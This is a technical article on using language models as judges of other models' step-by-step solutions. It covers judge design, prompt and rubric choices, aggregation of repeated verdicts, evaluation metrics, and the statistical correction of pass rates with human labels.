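# Using a strong language model to judge other models' solutions: accuracy, cost, dependence and transparency

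## What a judge model is, and the objection to relying on one

A judge model is a language model that grades the output of another language model. Developers use one for grading that a short program cannot do, such as rating an essay, picking the better of two chatbot replies, or checking the working in a solution to a mathematics problem. The practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) says it was adopted because human grading is expensive and hard to scale. The judge is often stronger than the model it grades, and it often belongs to a company that sells access to it but keeps the model itself private. Some researchers consider this arrangement unsuitable for the daily work of building a model because of its cost and because nobody outside the company can inspect the judge or stop it from changing.

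### Why a right answer is not enough

When a problem has a known answer, a program can grade solutions much more cheaply by comparing only the last line with the answer key, without checking the steps. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example of what this misses. Asked for 15% of 80, a model multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then writes that the product is 12 instead of 16. The two mistakes cancel to give the correct answer, so the solution passes.

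A solution can also have correct arithmetic and still prove nothing. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, use a word problem in which Jeff owns 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution justifies the figure of 20 trucks by the fact that 20 gives the correct total, but no step derives that number.

Estimates of how often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning vary widely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students check solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems. The models got 117 answers right, but the students judged the reasoning sound in only 58 of those. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had a sound solution. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found a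 much smaller share of flawed solutions in newer models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 solutions to hard physics questions. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24, or about one in six, contained a false step. Better models probably explain some of the difference, and so does the marking. Guo and colleagues count a guess or an unjustified leap as an error, whereas Yeadon and colleagues accept plausible claims without proof and count only false ones as errors.

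The rate also depends on which model solved the problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports that when expert graders required a valid proof as well as a right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%, a difference that ranking models by answers alone would not show.

Even so, not every wrong step is a serious fault. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, found that 49.5% of the solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the right answer. Sometimes the model relied on memorised knowledge that happened to match the answer key, and sometimes a later step corrected the mistake. Reasoning models also abandon many attempts in their long working, and according to *ReasoningFlow* (2026) most of the errors in that working are never used as premises for the final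 answer. The number of wrong steps is therefore a poor predictor of whether the answer is right. It matters more to someone who will read the steps, such as a pupil learning from them.

Judge models can also grade how severe a defect is. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models examined solutions by a model called nemotron-3-super to problems from AIME 2026, an American competition. The panel flagged an average of about one defect per solution with a right answer, 0.17 of them fatal, and 4.86 per solution with a wrong answer, 2.31 of them fatal. These counts include any mistakes the panel made, but they suggest that a right answer is decent evidence of sound reasoning, though well short of proof.

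Some work, such as a proof, has no final answer to compare with an answer key. Matching a solution against a reference solution does not help much either, because many different routes lead to the same answer, as Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*. Grading such work therefore requires reading the steps.

### Judges and what they output

A step-level judgement is a verdict on whether one step of a solution is correct, so it needs a definition of a wrong step. Yeadon and colleagues count a step as wrong if it contains a false claim, whether about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or what the solution did earlier. An abandoned approach counts as an error only if it includes a false claim. In a common form of the task, first-error identification, the judge names the earliest wrong step or reports that there is none. This avoids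 the harder and less reliable judgement of which of several mistakes made the solution fail.

The simplest judge is a prompted judge, a general language model that is given the problem, the solution and grading instructions but has not been trained to grade. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way, with one prompt to decide whether a solution contained a mistake and another to find the first incorrect step. A person then checked a portion of the verdicts.

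A fine-tuned evaluator is a model trained further to grade solutions, usually on examples that people or stronger models have already graded. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a fairly small one, with 8 billion parameters, on proofs that human experts had marked correct or incorrect. Some fine-tuned evaluators write critiques. Others, such as process reward models (PRMs), score each reasoning step, usually without explanation. Researchers built PRMs mainly to pick the best of many candidate solutions and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and feedback. They later began using PRMs to find errors for human readers.

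Models also differ in who holds them. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. If the owner publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable machines can download it, run it and keep that exact copy for good. Otherwise the model is proprietary, or closed, and users can reach it only through the owner's service. Sun and colleagues studied what happens inside a model while it grades a solution, but could do this only for four open-weight models. For closed models that do not reveal their full reasoning, they had to rely on summaries returned by the companies' services.

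Prompted judges and fine-tuned evaluators can each be proprietary or open-weight. Xia and colleagues note that two of the early PRMs, which are fine-tuned evaluators, were never released.

### Where grading enters development

Developers usually improve a model iteratively. In each round they change the model, have it solve a set of problems, grade the solutions and use the grades to choose the next change. The grades show whether the new version beats the last one and which kinds of problem it still gets wrong. Developers can also use them to select good solutions to train the model on.

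Parupudi (2025) carries out most of one round in *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models*. An older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, solved 1,000 school-level word problems and got 849 right. Parupudi then prompted a more capable model, GPT-4o mini, to find and classify the first point of failure in each of the other 151 solutions. It attributed 75 to faulty reasoning and 50 to miscalculation. Parupudi also grouped the sentences of all 1,000 solutions by topic, and one group, on counting combinations under restrictions, came entirely from failed solutions. The plan for the next round was to fine-tune the model on weak spots like that one. However, the judge looked for errors only in the solutions with wrong answers, and the analysis counted every sentence in the other 849 as a success, which is risky given the evidence on right answers reached through wrong steps.

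The risk grows over several rounds, because answers can improve while the reasoning does not. Xia and colleagues estimate that two versions of a mathematics model called WizardMath solved 18.7% and 31.0% of a problem set, but that about one in six correct answers from each version relied on a wrong step. A developer who tracked only the percentage of problems solved would have seen progress and missed the faulty reasoning.

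### How GPT-4 became the usual judge

The practice took its present form in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a cheap substitute for people's opinions of chatbots. They wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of answers. They also prompted GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to choose between the same pairs. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time, excluding ties. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. The paper's main finding was that GPT-4 matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people match one another.

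That result concerns which of two replies people prefer, and is little evidence of whether a model can find a wrong step in a derivation. In a small test in the same paper, with ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 under the plain grading prompt accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, even on elementary problems that it could solve when asked directly. Changes to the prompt reduced the number of these errors.

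Zheng and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare versions of their own chatbot, Vicuna, trained on different amounts of conversation. GPT-4 gave a version trained on a small, selected set 5.95 out of 10, and a version trained on nearly 80 times as much text 6.00. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the version trained on more text scored about ten points higher. GPT-4's grades reflected the change in style that both versions shared, but very little of the difference in knowledge.

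The use of GPT-4 as a judge spread quickly. In June 2023 LMSYS, the group behind the Chatbot Arena voting site, added GPT-4's grades to its public ranking of models (*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023). In October *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) called a proprietary model such as GPT-4 the "de facto standard" for evaluating long answers, and the following spring *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) described GPT-4 as "typically the default choice", though both papers proposed alternatives.

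### The objection

Xia and colleagues apply the complaint to reasoning steps. Prompting a model to judge a solution, they write, usually takes a very powerful one, often GPT-4, and this "may not be practical for iterative model development due to cost and transparency concerns". They then present ReasonEval, a family of open fine-tuned evaluators that score each step. The objection takes up a single sentence of their paper and carries a "may". Written out in full, with the missing parts supplied from other papers that make the same complaint, it has five premises:

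1. **Development needs many comparable judgements.** A team that tries twenty versions of a model on 500 problems has 10,000 solutions to grade, and a grade given to the last version has to mean the same as one given to the first.
2. **Judging steps well takes a very strong model.** Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, hold that reliable checking of open-ended proofs requires the strongest models. They chose problems with known answers for their own benchmark so that a weaker judge would do.
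3. **Such models are proprietary, and expensive at that volume.** Petrov and colleagues call the cost prohibitive at scale, as Kim and colleagues had done three years earlier.
4. **A proprietary judge can change or disappear, and its users can neither inspect it nor rerun it later.** Kim and colleagues complained of "uncontrolled versioning", meaning that the owner updates the model when it likes. Zheng and colleagues had already expected absolute scores to fluctuate if the judge model changed.
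5. **An open evaluator fine-tuned for the task judges about as well.** Xia and colleagues report that theirs did better than a prompted GPT-4 on the test set they built.

The conclusion is that developers should grade with the fine-tuned evaluator.

The complaints about cost and control are separate. A free judge that changed halfway through a project would still spoil the comparison between early and late versions, and a judge that never changed could still cost more than a university group can afford. Cost seems to have mattered more in practice, since *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that the cost of proprietary models motivated research on open and fine-tuned evaluators.

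The practical case for a fine-tuned evaluator depends on the claim that it judges about as well as the proprietary model. If it doesn't, a developer who switches to it saves money and gains control but gets less accurate grades. Developers can also replace the proprietary judge with a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for judging. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which needed a judge for a different task, also found proprietary evaluators costly at scale and harder to reproduce. It instead prompted Qwen3-32B, a general open-weight model that the researchers could run on their own machines.

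## How a prompted model grades a solution

A prompted judge works the same way whether its weights are open or closed. A program pastes the problem and the solution into a fixed set of instructions, sends the text to the model and extracts a verdict from the reply. The developer makes several design choices, and each can change the verdict on the same solution.

A solution printed by Xia and colleagues illustrates most of these choices. The problem is to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, which give a point's distance r from the origin and its angle θ from the positive x-axis. The answer must have r > 0 and 0 ≤ θ < 2π. The point lies three units straight up the y-axis, so the answer is (3, π/2). A fine-tuned version of the open-weight model LLaMA-2 wrote a solution that runs, in shortened form with one sentence to a step:

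1. The formulas are r = √(x² + y²) and θ = arctan(y/x).
2. Here x = 0 and y = 3, so substitute them.
3. r = √(0² + 3²) = 3.
4. θ = arctan(3/0) = arctan(∞) = π/2.
5. This θ is not in the range [0, 2π), so subtract 2π.
6. The coordinates are (3, π/2 − 2π) = (3, −π/2).
7. Answer: (3, 5π/2).

The model finds the correct angle, π/2, in step 4, then rejects it in step 5 even though it is within the allowed range. Step 6 miscalculates π/2 − 2π, which is −3π/2. Step 7 doesn't follow from step 6. Its angle is the correct one plus a full turn, so it describes the correct point but is outside the allowed range.

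### Splitting the solution into steps

A program first has to split the solution into numbered steps so that the judge can identify which one is wrong. Xia and colleagues suggest splitting at line breaks or full stops. Two of the mathematics models they studied, Abel and WizardMath, label their own steps, which makes this easy. For the LLaMA-2 solutions, they split at blank lines. Simple rules like these can fail, since a program that splits at every full stop, for example, also splits the number 0.5.

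The size of the steps affects what a verdict means. If steps 3 and 4 above were combined, a judge that objected to the calculation of θ would also have to reject the correct calculation of r. But when steps are very short, many of them, like step 2, contain almost nothing that could be wrong.

### Choosing the task

The most detailed task is to label every step. Xia and colleagues use three labels: positive for a correct step that helps, neutral for a correct step that makes no progress, and negative for a wrong step. Steps 5, 6 and 7 are negative, and step 2 is arguably neutral. Steps after the first mistake are harder to label, because a later step can follow logically from a false one. If the model had subtracted correctly in step 6, one judge could reject the step for its false premise and another could accept it for its correct arithmetic. First-error identification avoids this because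 the judge only has to name step 5.

A judge can also give one verdict on the whole solution, which here is "wrong". Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) have models judge competition proofs this way in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. On one of their test sets, they count a proof as correct only if human graders gave it all seven marks. A developer can use such verdicts to compare two versions of a model, but not to find out what to fix.

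When grading against a reference, the judge compares the final answer with a known one, in this case (3, π/2). A program that compares the two strings would report a mismatch. A model judge might accept 5π/2 because both angles point in the same direction. To reach the right verdict, "incorrect", it has to check the angle against the range given in the problem.

The remaining task is to give a numerical rating. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges of reasoning steps, has the judge rate the validity of each step from −1 to +1. Ratings can separate solutions that would get the same yes-or-no verdict, but someone has to decide which ratings count as a rejection. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o gave 0, defined as "partially correct", to six consecutive steps that rested on the wrong trigonometric formula. The paper's accuracy figure for that example counts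 each 0 as a rejection. If only scores below 0 had counted, GPT-4o would have missed all six.

Whole-number ratings also produce ties. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model rate pairs of attempts at command-line computing tasks, and 27% of the comparisons ended in a tie under ordinary scoring. Their remedy is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it before writing one. Suppose the model puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on 5 for one solution, and 60% on 4 and 40% on 3 for another. Ordinary scoring gives both a 4, while the weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6. With a 20-level scale, this averaging raised the share of pairs in which the model preferred the successful attempt from 73.1% to 77.5%. Kwok and colleagues offer a two-stage workaround for proprietary services that don't reveal these probabilities.

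### Writing the instructions and the rubric

Published prompts vary a lot in how much instruction they give the judge. Zeng and colleagues wrote an early one for MR-GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems with graded solutions, and Xia and colleagues print a slightly modified version. It presents the solution as a student's work and sets three tasks: examine the solution step by step, declare it correct or wrong, and give the number of the first wrong step, or "N/A" if there is none. It also specifies the reply format and forbids any introduction or closing remarks. It does not define what counts as an error, and its instruction to look for the misunderstandings "that led to the incorrect solution" presupposes that the solution is incorrect.

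Song and colleagues give more guidance. Their prompt tells the model to act as an evaluator of mathematical reasoning and rate each step for validity and redundancy. The redundancy scale runs from −1 for an essential step to +1 for an unnecessary one. The judge must rate each step independently and return only two lists of numbers, each with one number per step. Two worked examples show the expected format.

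Huang and colleagues' checklist requires the judge to confirm that the solution reaches the conclusion the problem asked for, that every calculation is right, that each theorem's conditions hold where the solution uses it, and that the solution adds no assumptions of its own. They also tell the judge to accept a solution with only minor, easily fixed faults, such as a typo, and to reject one with a critical error, such as using a theorem when its conditions don't hold.

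Even this rubric leaves step 4 of the example open. Division by zero is undefined, so 3/0 has no value, and the formula θ = arctan(y/x) doesn't apply when x is 0. A strict judge can therefore call step 4 a formula used without its conditions and name it as the first error. A lenient judge can read arctan(∞) as loose notation for a limit, note that the angle is right, and name step 5. (A very strict judge might even blame step 1, which states the formula without its condition.) The verdicts on the whole solution agree, but those on individual steps don't:

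| Task | Lenient rubric | Strict rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Label every step | 1–4 correct, 5–7 wrong | 1–3 correct, 4–7 wrong |
| Name the first error | Step 5 | Step 4 |
| Judge the whole solution | Wrong | Wrong |
| Compare the answer with (3, π/2) | Incorrect, angle out of range | Incorrect, angle out of range |
| Rate the solution from 1 to 20 | Low, but no one number is right | Probably lower still |

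A developer who wants the judge to locate the first error needs to specify in the prompt what counts as an error, for instance by telling the judge to ignore improper notation when the result is true. Otherwise two equally capable judges can give different answers, and so can the same judge on two runs.

### Supplying a reference answer

The developer can also give the judge the correct answer. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on extracting final answers from models' replies, includes a prompt of this kind used with GPT-4. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and uses the reference to decide whether the model is right.

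A judge given a reference answer doesn't need to solve the problem itself. In the polar example, a judge that knows the angle should be π/2 only has to find where the solution departs from that value, which is step 5. A reference answer helps most when the problem is too hard for the judge to solve. It helps less when a solution reaches the right answer through wrong steps, because the judge may check the working less carefully once the answer matches. For a proof, the developer can supply a full reference solution instead, but the judge may then reject a valid proof that takes a different route.

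A wrong reference can be worse than no reference. Suppose the answer key mistakenly gives (3, 3π/2). The angles 3π/2 and −π/2 point in the same direction, so the false coordinates in step 6 would look right, except that −π/2 is outside the required range. A judge that relied on the key would probably mark step 4 as the error instead, though that is the only step where the solution had the correct angle. The developer could warn the judge that the key may contain mistakes, but the judge would then have to solve the problem to check the key, which is the work the reference was meant to save.

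### Letting the judge reason first

A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what comes before it. The working can therefore affect the verdict only if it comes before the verdict. For example, a judge that first writes out that π/2 is about 1.57 and 2π about 6.28 can use those values to find that step 5 is false before giving its verdict.

When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 write "correct" or "incorrect" on the first line and a short explanation below, its accuracy was 84.2%. Accuracy rose to 88.4% when it reasoned step by step before giving its judgement, though the task was to compare final answers, not to check steps. The MR-GSM8K prompt also puts the examination before the verdict. Song and colleagues ask only for the two lists of ratings, so a model that doesn't reason privately before replying has to rate every step without working through it first.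 The order probably matters less for recent reasoning models, which reason privately anyway.

### Getting a verdict that a program can read

A program has to read the replies when there are thousands of solutions to grade, so the prompt needs to specify their format. The MR-GSM8K prompt allows only "correct" or "wrong" on the verdict line. Huang and colleagues have the judge write "true" or "false" between a pair of labelled tags. Song and colleagues require JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The exact wording matters because a program that searches for "correct" will also find it inside "incorrect" and record a rejection as an acceptance.

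A poor extraction rule can greatly distort a model's score. Yu and colleagues showed this for the answers of models under test, not for judges' verdicts. They applied the rules of three evaluation tools to Llama 3 8B's answers to a set of school-level problems. The model scored 80.3% and 77.0% with two of the tools, but 2.2% with the third, whose rule failed to find most of the answers.

Some replies will break the format whatever the prompt specifies. The judge may return six ratings for seven steps, leaving no way to tell which step is unrated. It may also call a solution "correct" and then name step 5 as the first error, which a program can parse but can't interpret. Yu and colleagues use the label "[No valid answer]" for replies that are off topic or waver between answers without settling on one. They argue that scoring such replies as wrong would test whether a model follows formatting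 instructions, when the aim is to test its reasoning.

If the program that reads the judge's verdicts counts every unreadable reply as a rejection, the judge will appear better at catching errors than it is, and if it counts them as acceptances, the judge will appear more lenient. Dropping these replies also skews the results if the judge tends to break the format on long or difficult solutions, because the remaining solutions are easier than the full set. A sensible procedure is to ask the judge again once or twice, record any reply that is still unreadable as missing, and report the number missing.

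### Combining repeated verdicts

Most judges involve some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. Developers can run the judge several times and combine the verdicts. Majority voting takes the most common verdict. A stricter rule, which Huang and colleagues call pessimistic verification, accepts a proof only if every independent run accepts it.

The choice of rule also affects where the judge places the first error. If five of eight passes on the polar solution flag step 5 and three flag step 4, a majority vote gives step 5, but taking the earliest step flagged by any pass gives step 4.

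Huang and colleagues report figures from which we can work out how eight passes should perform when judging whole proofs. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 300 graded solutions to Olympiad-level problems. In a single pass, it accepted 92.3% of the correct proofs (its true positive rate, or TPR) and had a balanced F1 of 0.78. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the TPR and the true negative rate (TNR), the share of flawed proofs that the judge rejects, so the TNR must have been about 67.5%.

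Suppose first that the errors of separate passes are independent, like separate tosses of a coin. A correct proof then survives eight pessimistic passes with probability 0.923⁸, or about 0.53. A flawed proof survives with probability 0.325⁸, or about 0.0001. The corresponding figures for majority voting come from adding up the chances of five or more acceptances out of eight, with a tie counting as a rejection:

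| Rule, if errors were independent | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 92.3% | 67.5% | 0.78 |
| Majority of eight | 99.8% | 92.0% | 0.96 |
| Pessimistic, eight passes | 52.7% | 99.99% | 0.69 |

If errors are independent across passes, majority voting works very well, and pessimistic verification does worse than a single pass because it rejects almost half of the correct proofs. Huang and colleagues found, however, that adding passes to majority voting barely changed the results, while twelve pessimistic passes raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 to 0.87. Independent errors would have lowered it to about 0.55, because only 38% of correct proofs would have passed all twelve checks. For the score to reach 0.87, at least 77% must have passed.

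The errors are correlated because every pass uses the same model and the same prompt on the same proof, so a flaw missed on one pass is likely to be missed on the others. Suppose that 60% of flawed proofs have obvious errors, which the judge catches 95% of the time, and 40% have subtle ones, which it catches 25% of the time. One pass then rejects 67% of flawed proofs. A majority vote over eight passes rejects about 65%, because it catches almost all the obvious errors but few of the subtle ones, which are usually caught on only a minority of passes. Pessimistic verification rejects 96%, since only one of the eight passes has to find an error. Similarly, the judge accepts a clearly written correct proof almost every time, and repeated false alarms fall mainly on a minority of unusual correct proofs.

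Correct proofs with small blemishes are the most at risk of being wrongly rejected. If the polar solution had stopped after step 4 and answered (3, π/2), its only fault would be the expression arctan(3/0). If each pass had a one-in-ten chance of treating that as a fatal error, eight pessimistic passes would reject the solution 57% of the time.

Reading a whole proof twelve times is also wasteful, so Huang and colleagues developed a progressive version. The judge checks the entire proof, then each half, then each quarter, with the full text in view throughout. It stops as soon as it finds an error, so three rounds take at most seven checks. With GPT-5-mini, this method reached a balanced F1 of 0.85, close to the 0.87 from twelve full readings, and used about a fifth of the tokens (the pieces of text providers charge for).

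Whether this strictness improves grading depends on how sound the judge's objections are. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had marked correct but GPT-5-mini had rejected under the progressive method. The model had found a critical error that the graders missed in ten of them and had objected to something minor in six. Its objection was nonsense in only four. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open-weight model, 18 of 20 such objections were nonsense. The progressive method still raised its balanced F1 from 0.52 to 0.79, because a single pass had missed so many flawed proofs.

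## How a judge is scored, and what its errors do to comparisons

To test a judge, researchers give it solutions that experts have already marked and compare its verdicts with theirs. The judge can accept a correct step (a true positive, TP) or reject it (a false negative, FN), and it can reject a wrong step (a true negative, TN) or accept it (a false positive, FP). Researchers combine these four counts into several metrics, some of which give a useless judge a respectable score.

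### Why plain accuracy misleads

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models wrote to recent competition problems. They found 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. A judge that accepted every step without reading it would therefore agree with them 58% of the time, but it does much worse on most other measures:

| Measure | Formula | Judge that accepts everything |
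|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all steps | 58% |
| TPR | TP / (TP + FN) | 100% |
| TNR | TN / (TN + FP) | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | 50% |
| Balanced F1 | 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR) | 0 |
| Macro F1 | Average of 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0.37 |
| AUC | Chance that a random correct step scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half | 0.5 |

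Real judges can come close to this. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct.

A judge that accepts everything has the same balanced accuracy as a coin toss, but its balanced F1 is zero because a harmonic mean is zero when either rate is zero. Less extreme judges can also have the same balanced accuracy but different balanced F1. A judge with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 45% has a balanced accuracy of 70%, the same as a judge with 70% on both, but its balanced F1 is 0.61 rather than 0.70.

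Macro F1, which is easy to confuse with balanced F1, averages two ordinary F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for wrong steps. For the accept-everything judge, these are 0.73 and 0. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that macro F1 depends on the share of correct steps in the test set. A judge whose TPR and TNR stay at 80% has a macro F1 of 0.80 when half the steps are correct but 0.66 when nine-tenths are. Some papers also write "F1" when they mean balanced F1, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

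AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to judges that give each step a score, as PRMs do. The curve plots the TPR against the share of wrong steps accepted, for every possible cut-off. AUC measures how well the scores separate correct from wrong steps, regardless of the cut-off. A judge that gives every correct step 0.9 and every wrong step 0.7 has a perfect AUC of 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it accepts every step.

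### From single steps to whole solutions

Pandit and colleagues count a solution as correct only if every step is correct. Under that rule, a small error rate on steps becomes a large error rate on solutions. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct steps and its errors are independent. It would then accept a correct ten-step solution with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and a correct twenty-step solution only 36% of the time. To accept 95% of correct ten-step solutions, it would have to accept 99.5% of correct steps. Wrongly rejected steps probably cluster in certain solutions, so more correct solutions would pass than if the errors were independent.

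False alarms also make the judge look better at catching flawed solutions. A judge that detects wrong steps half the time can reject a ten-step solution with one wrong step about 68% of the time, because it often objects to one of the nine correct steps. First-error identification exposes this because the judge has to name the wrong step.

### What a judge's errors do to a comparison

The objection's first premise was that development needs many comparable judgements. Both the number needed and what makes them comparable depend on the judge's error rates.

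Let p be the share of a model's solutions that are correct. The judge accepts a share TPR of those and wrongly accepts a share 1 − TNR of the others, so:

observed pass rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

When a new version solves a problem that the old one got wrong, the chance that the judge accepts the solution rises from 1 − TNR to TPR. The observed change in pass rate is therefore the true change multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts everything or guesses at random.

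*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a TPR of 78.9% and a TNR of 73.3% for GPT-5.5 on advanced proofs. These rates give a J of 0.522, so only about half of any improvement appears in the observed pass rate. If the true share of correct solutions rises from 60% to 62%, the observed pass rate rises by about one point, from 58.0% to 59.1%.

The number of solutions needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so smaller differences take more data. For an 80% chance of detecting the two-point rise at the 5% significance level, a developer with perfect grades needs about 9,300 solutions from each version. With this judge, the developer needs nearly 35,000, roughly 3.7 times as many. These figures assume that each version solves a separate sample of problems, and using the same problems for both usually reduces them. With 500 problems per version,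 a team could reliably detect a rise of eight or nine points using perfect grades, or about sixteen using this judge.

The comparison is still fair, provided that the judge and its error rates stay the same. Every version's score shrinks towards the same value, so a better version still gets a higher expected score. Changing the judge removes that guarantee. On the same proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 had a TPR of 96.4% and a TNR of 37.9%, which makes it a much more lenient judge:

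| True share correct | Observed with GPT-5.5's rates | Observed with Claude Opus 4.8's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 47.6% | 75.8% |
| 60% | 58.0% | 82.7% |
| 62% | 59.1% | 83.4% |
| 90% | 73.7% | 93.0% |

If the developer switches from the first judge to the second, the measured score of an unchanged model whose true score is 60% rises from about 58% to 83%. The real two-point improvement appears as about one point under either judge, so the roughly 25-point change from switching judges would hide it. If the developer kept the old version's solutions, regrading them with the new judge would make the two versions comparable again.

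The table also shows that a pass rate close to the truth does not mean the judge is good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overrates models below a certain true accuracy and underrates those above it. For GPT-5.5's rates the crossover is at 56%, so its estimate for the 60% model is nearly right only because that model's accuracy happens to be close to the crossover. For Claude Opus 4.8's rates the crossover is at about 95%, so it overrates almost every model.

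J also gives a reason to choose judges by balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1) / 2 and so ranks them in the same order. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 chatbot replies, 83 of which broke a safety policy. The first judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, and the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second was more accurate, at 90% against 85%, only because most replies were harmless, but the first preserves more of a true difference between models, at 61% against 49%. In their simulation of 100,000 such choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy gave the judge that ranked models best in 75% of cases, and choosing by plain accuracy did so in 68%. Balanced F1 is less suited to this purpose, since it penalises a lopsided judge even when J is just as high. That penalty makes more sense when the developer wants to find errors, because a lenient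 judge misses many of them.

### When the error rates change with the model

All of this assumes that the judge has the same TPR and TNR on every version, and there is good evidence that it often doesn't. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions, counting a solution as correct if its final answer was correct. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones tend to build coherent arguments on an early error. TPRs rose only slightly as the solvers got stronger.

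Two successive versions of one model will usually differ less than those two solvers, but even a small change in the judge's TNR can distort the comparison. Suppose GPT-5.5's TNR falls from 73.3% to 68.3% on the new version's solutions. For a model with a true pass rate of 60%, that adds two points to the observed pass rate, twice the effect of the real improvement in the earlier example. If the new version's true pass rate had dropped from 60% to 57%, it would still score 58.6%, above the old version's 58.0%. Keeping the judge fixed is therefore necessary for a fair comparison but not sufficient.

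A judge that agrees closely with human graders can still rank models wrongly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 85% agreement can misstate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction. In the worst case, it could overrate one model and underrate another, and rank them wrongly unless their true scores differed by more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing the right order would take agreement above 99% on each model. Real judges rarely come close to this worst case, but an agreement figure alone can't rule it out.

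### Correcting the pass rate with human labels

A judge's verdicts alone don't show how often it is wrong. An observed pass rate of 58% could come from an imperfect judge scoring a model that solves 60% of the problems, or from a perfect judge scoring one that solves 58%. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for judges that compare pairs of replies, and uses a few trusted labels to test assumptions about a judge's bias.

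With human labels for a sample of solutions, a developer can estimate the judge's TPR and TNR and solve the pass-rate formula for p:

corrected share = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

With GPT-5.5's rates and an observed 58.0%, the result is 0.313 / 0.522, or 60%. The method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to correct for errors in screening tests.

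Because the formula divides by J, it also magnifies errors in the estimated rates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, about 200 human labels give a 95% confidence interval just under ten points wide, even with unlimited judge verdicts. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so an interval two points wide would require about 5,000 labels.

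In that case, the developer might do better to have people grade a sample and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the judge's TPR and TNR are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than human grading alone with the same number of labels. GPT-5.5's rates on the proofs are below that. For a model with 60% accuracy, their formula implies that the corrected estimate needs about 2.7 times as many labels as human grading alone for the same precision.

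A second method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the labels. It takes the judge's pass rate on a large set of solutions and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on a small labelled set. Dorner and colleagues describe a version that weights the judge's contribution by how informative it is, so in theory it never does worse than the human labels alone. With GPT-5.5's rates as a judge and a model whose true pass rate is 60%, 100 human labels become worth at most about 137 used alone. Dorner and colleagues also prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction of this kind can make the labels worth more than twice their number. Larger gains are possible when judging a solution is much easier than producing one, which is sometimes the case.

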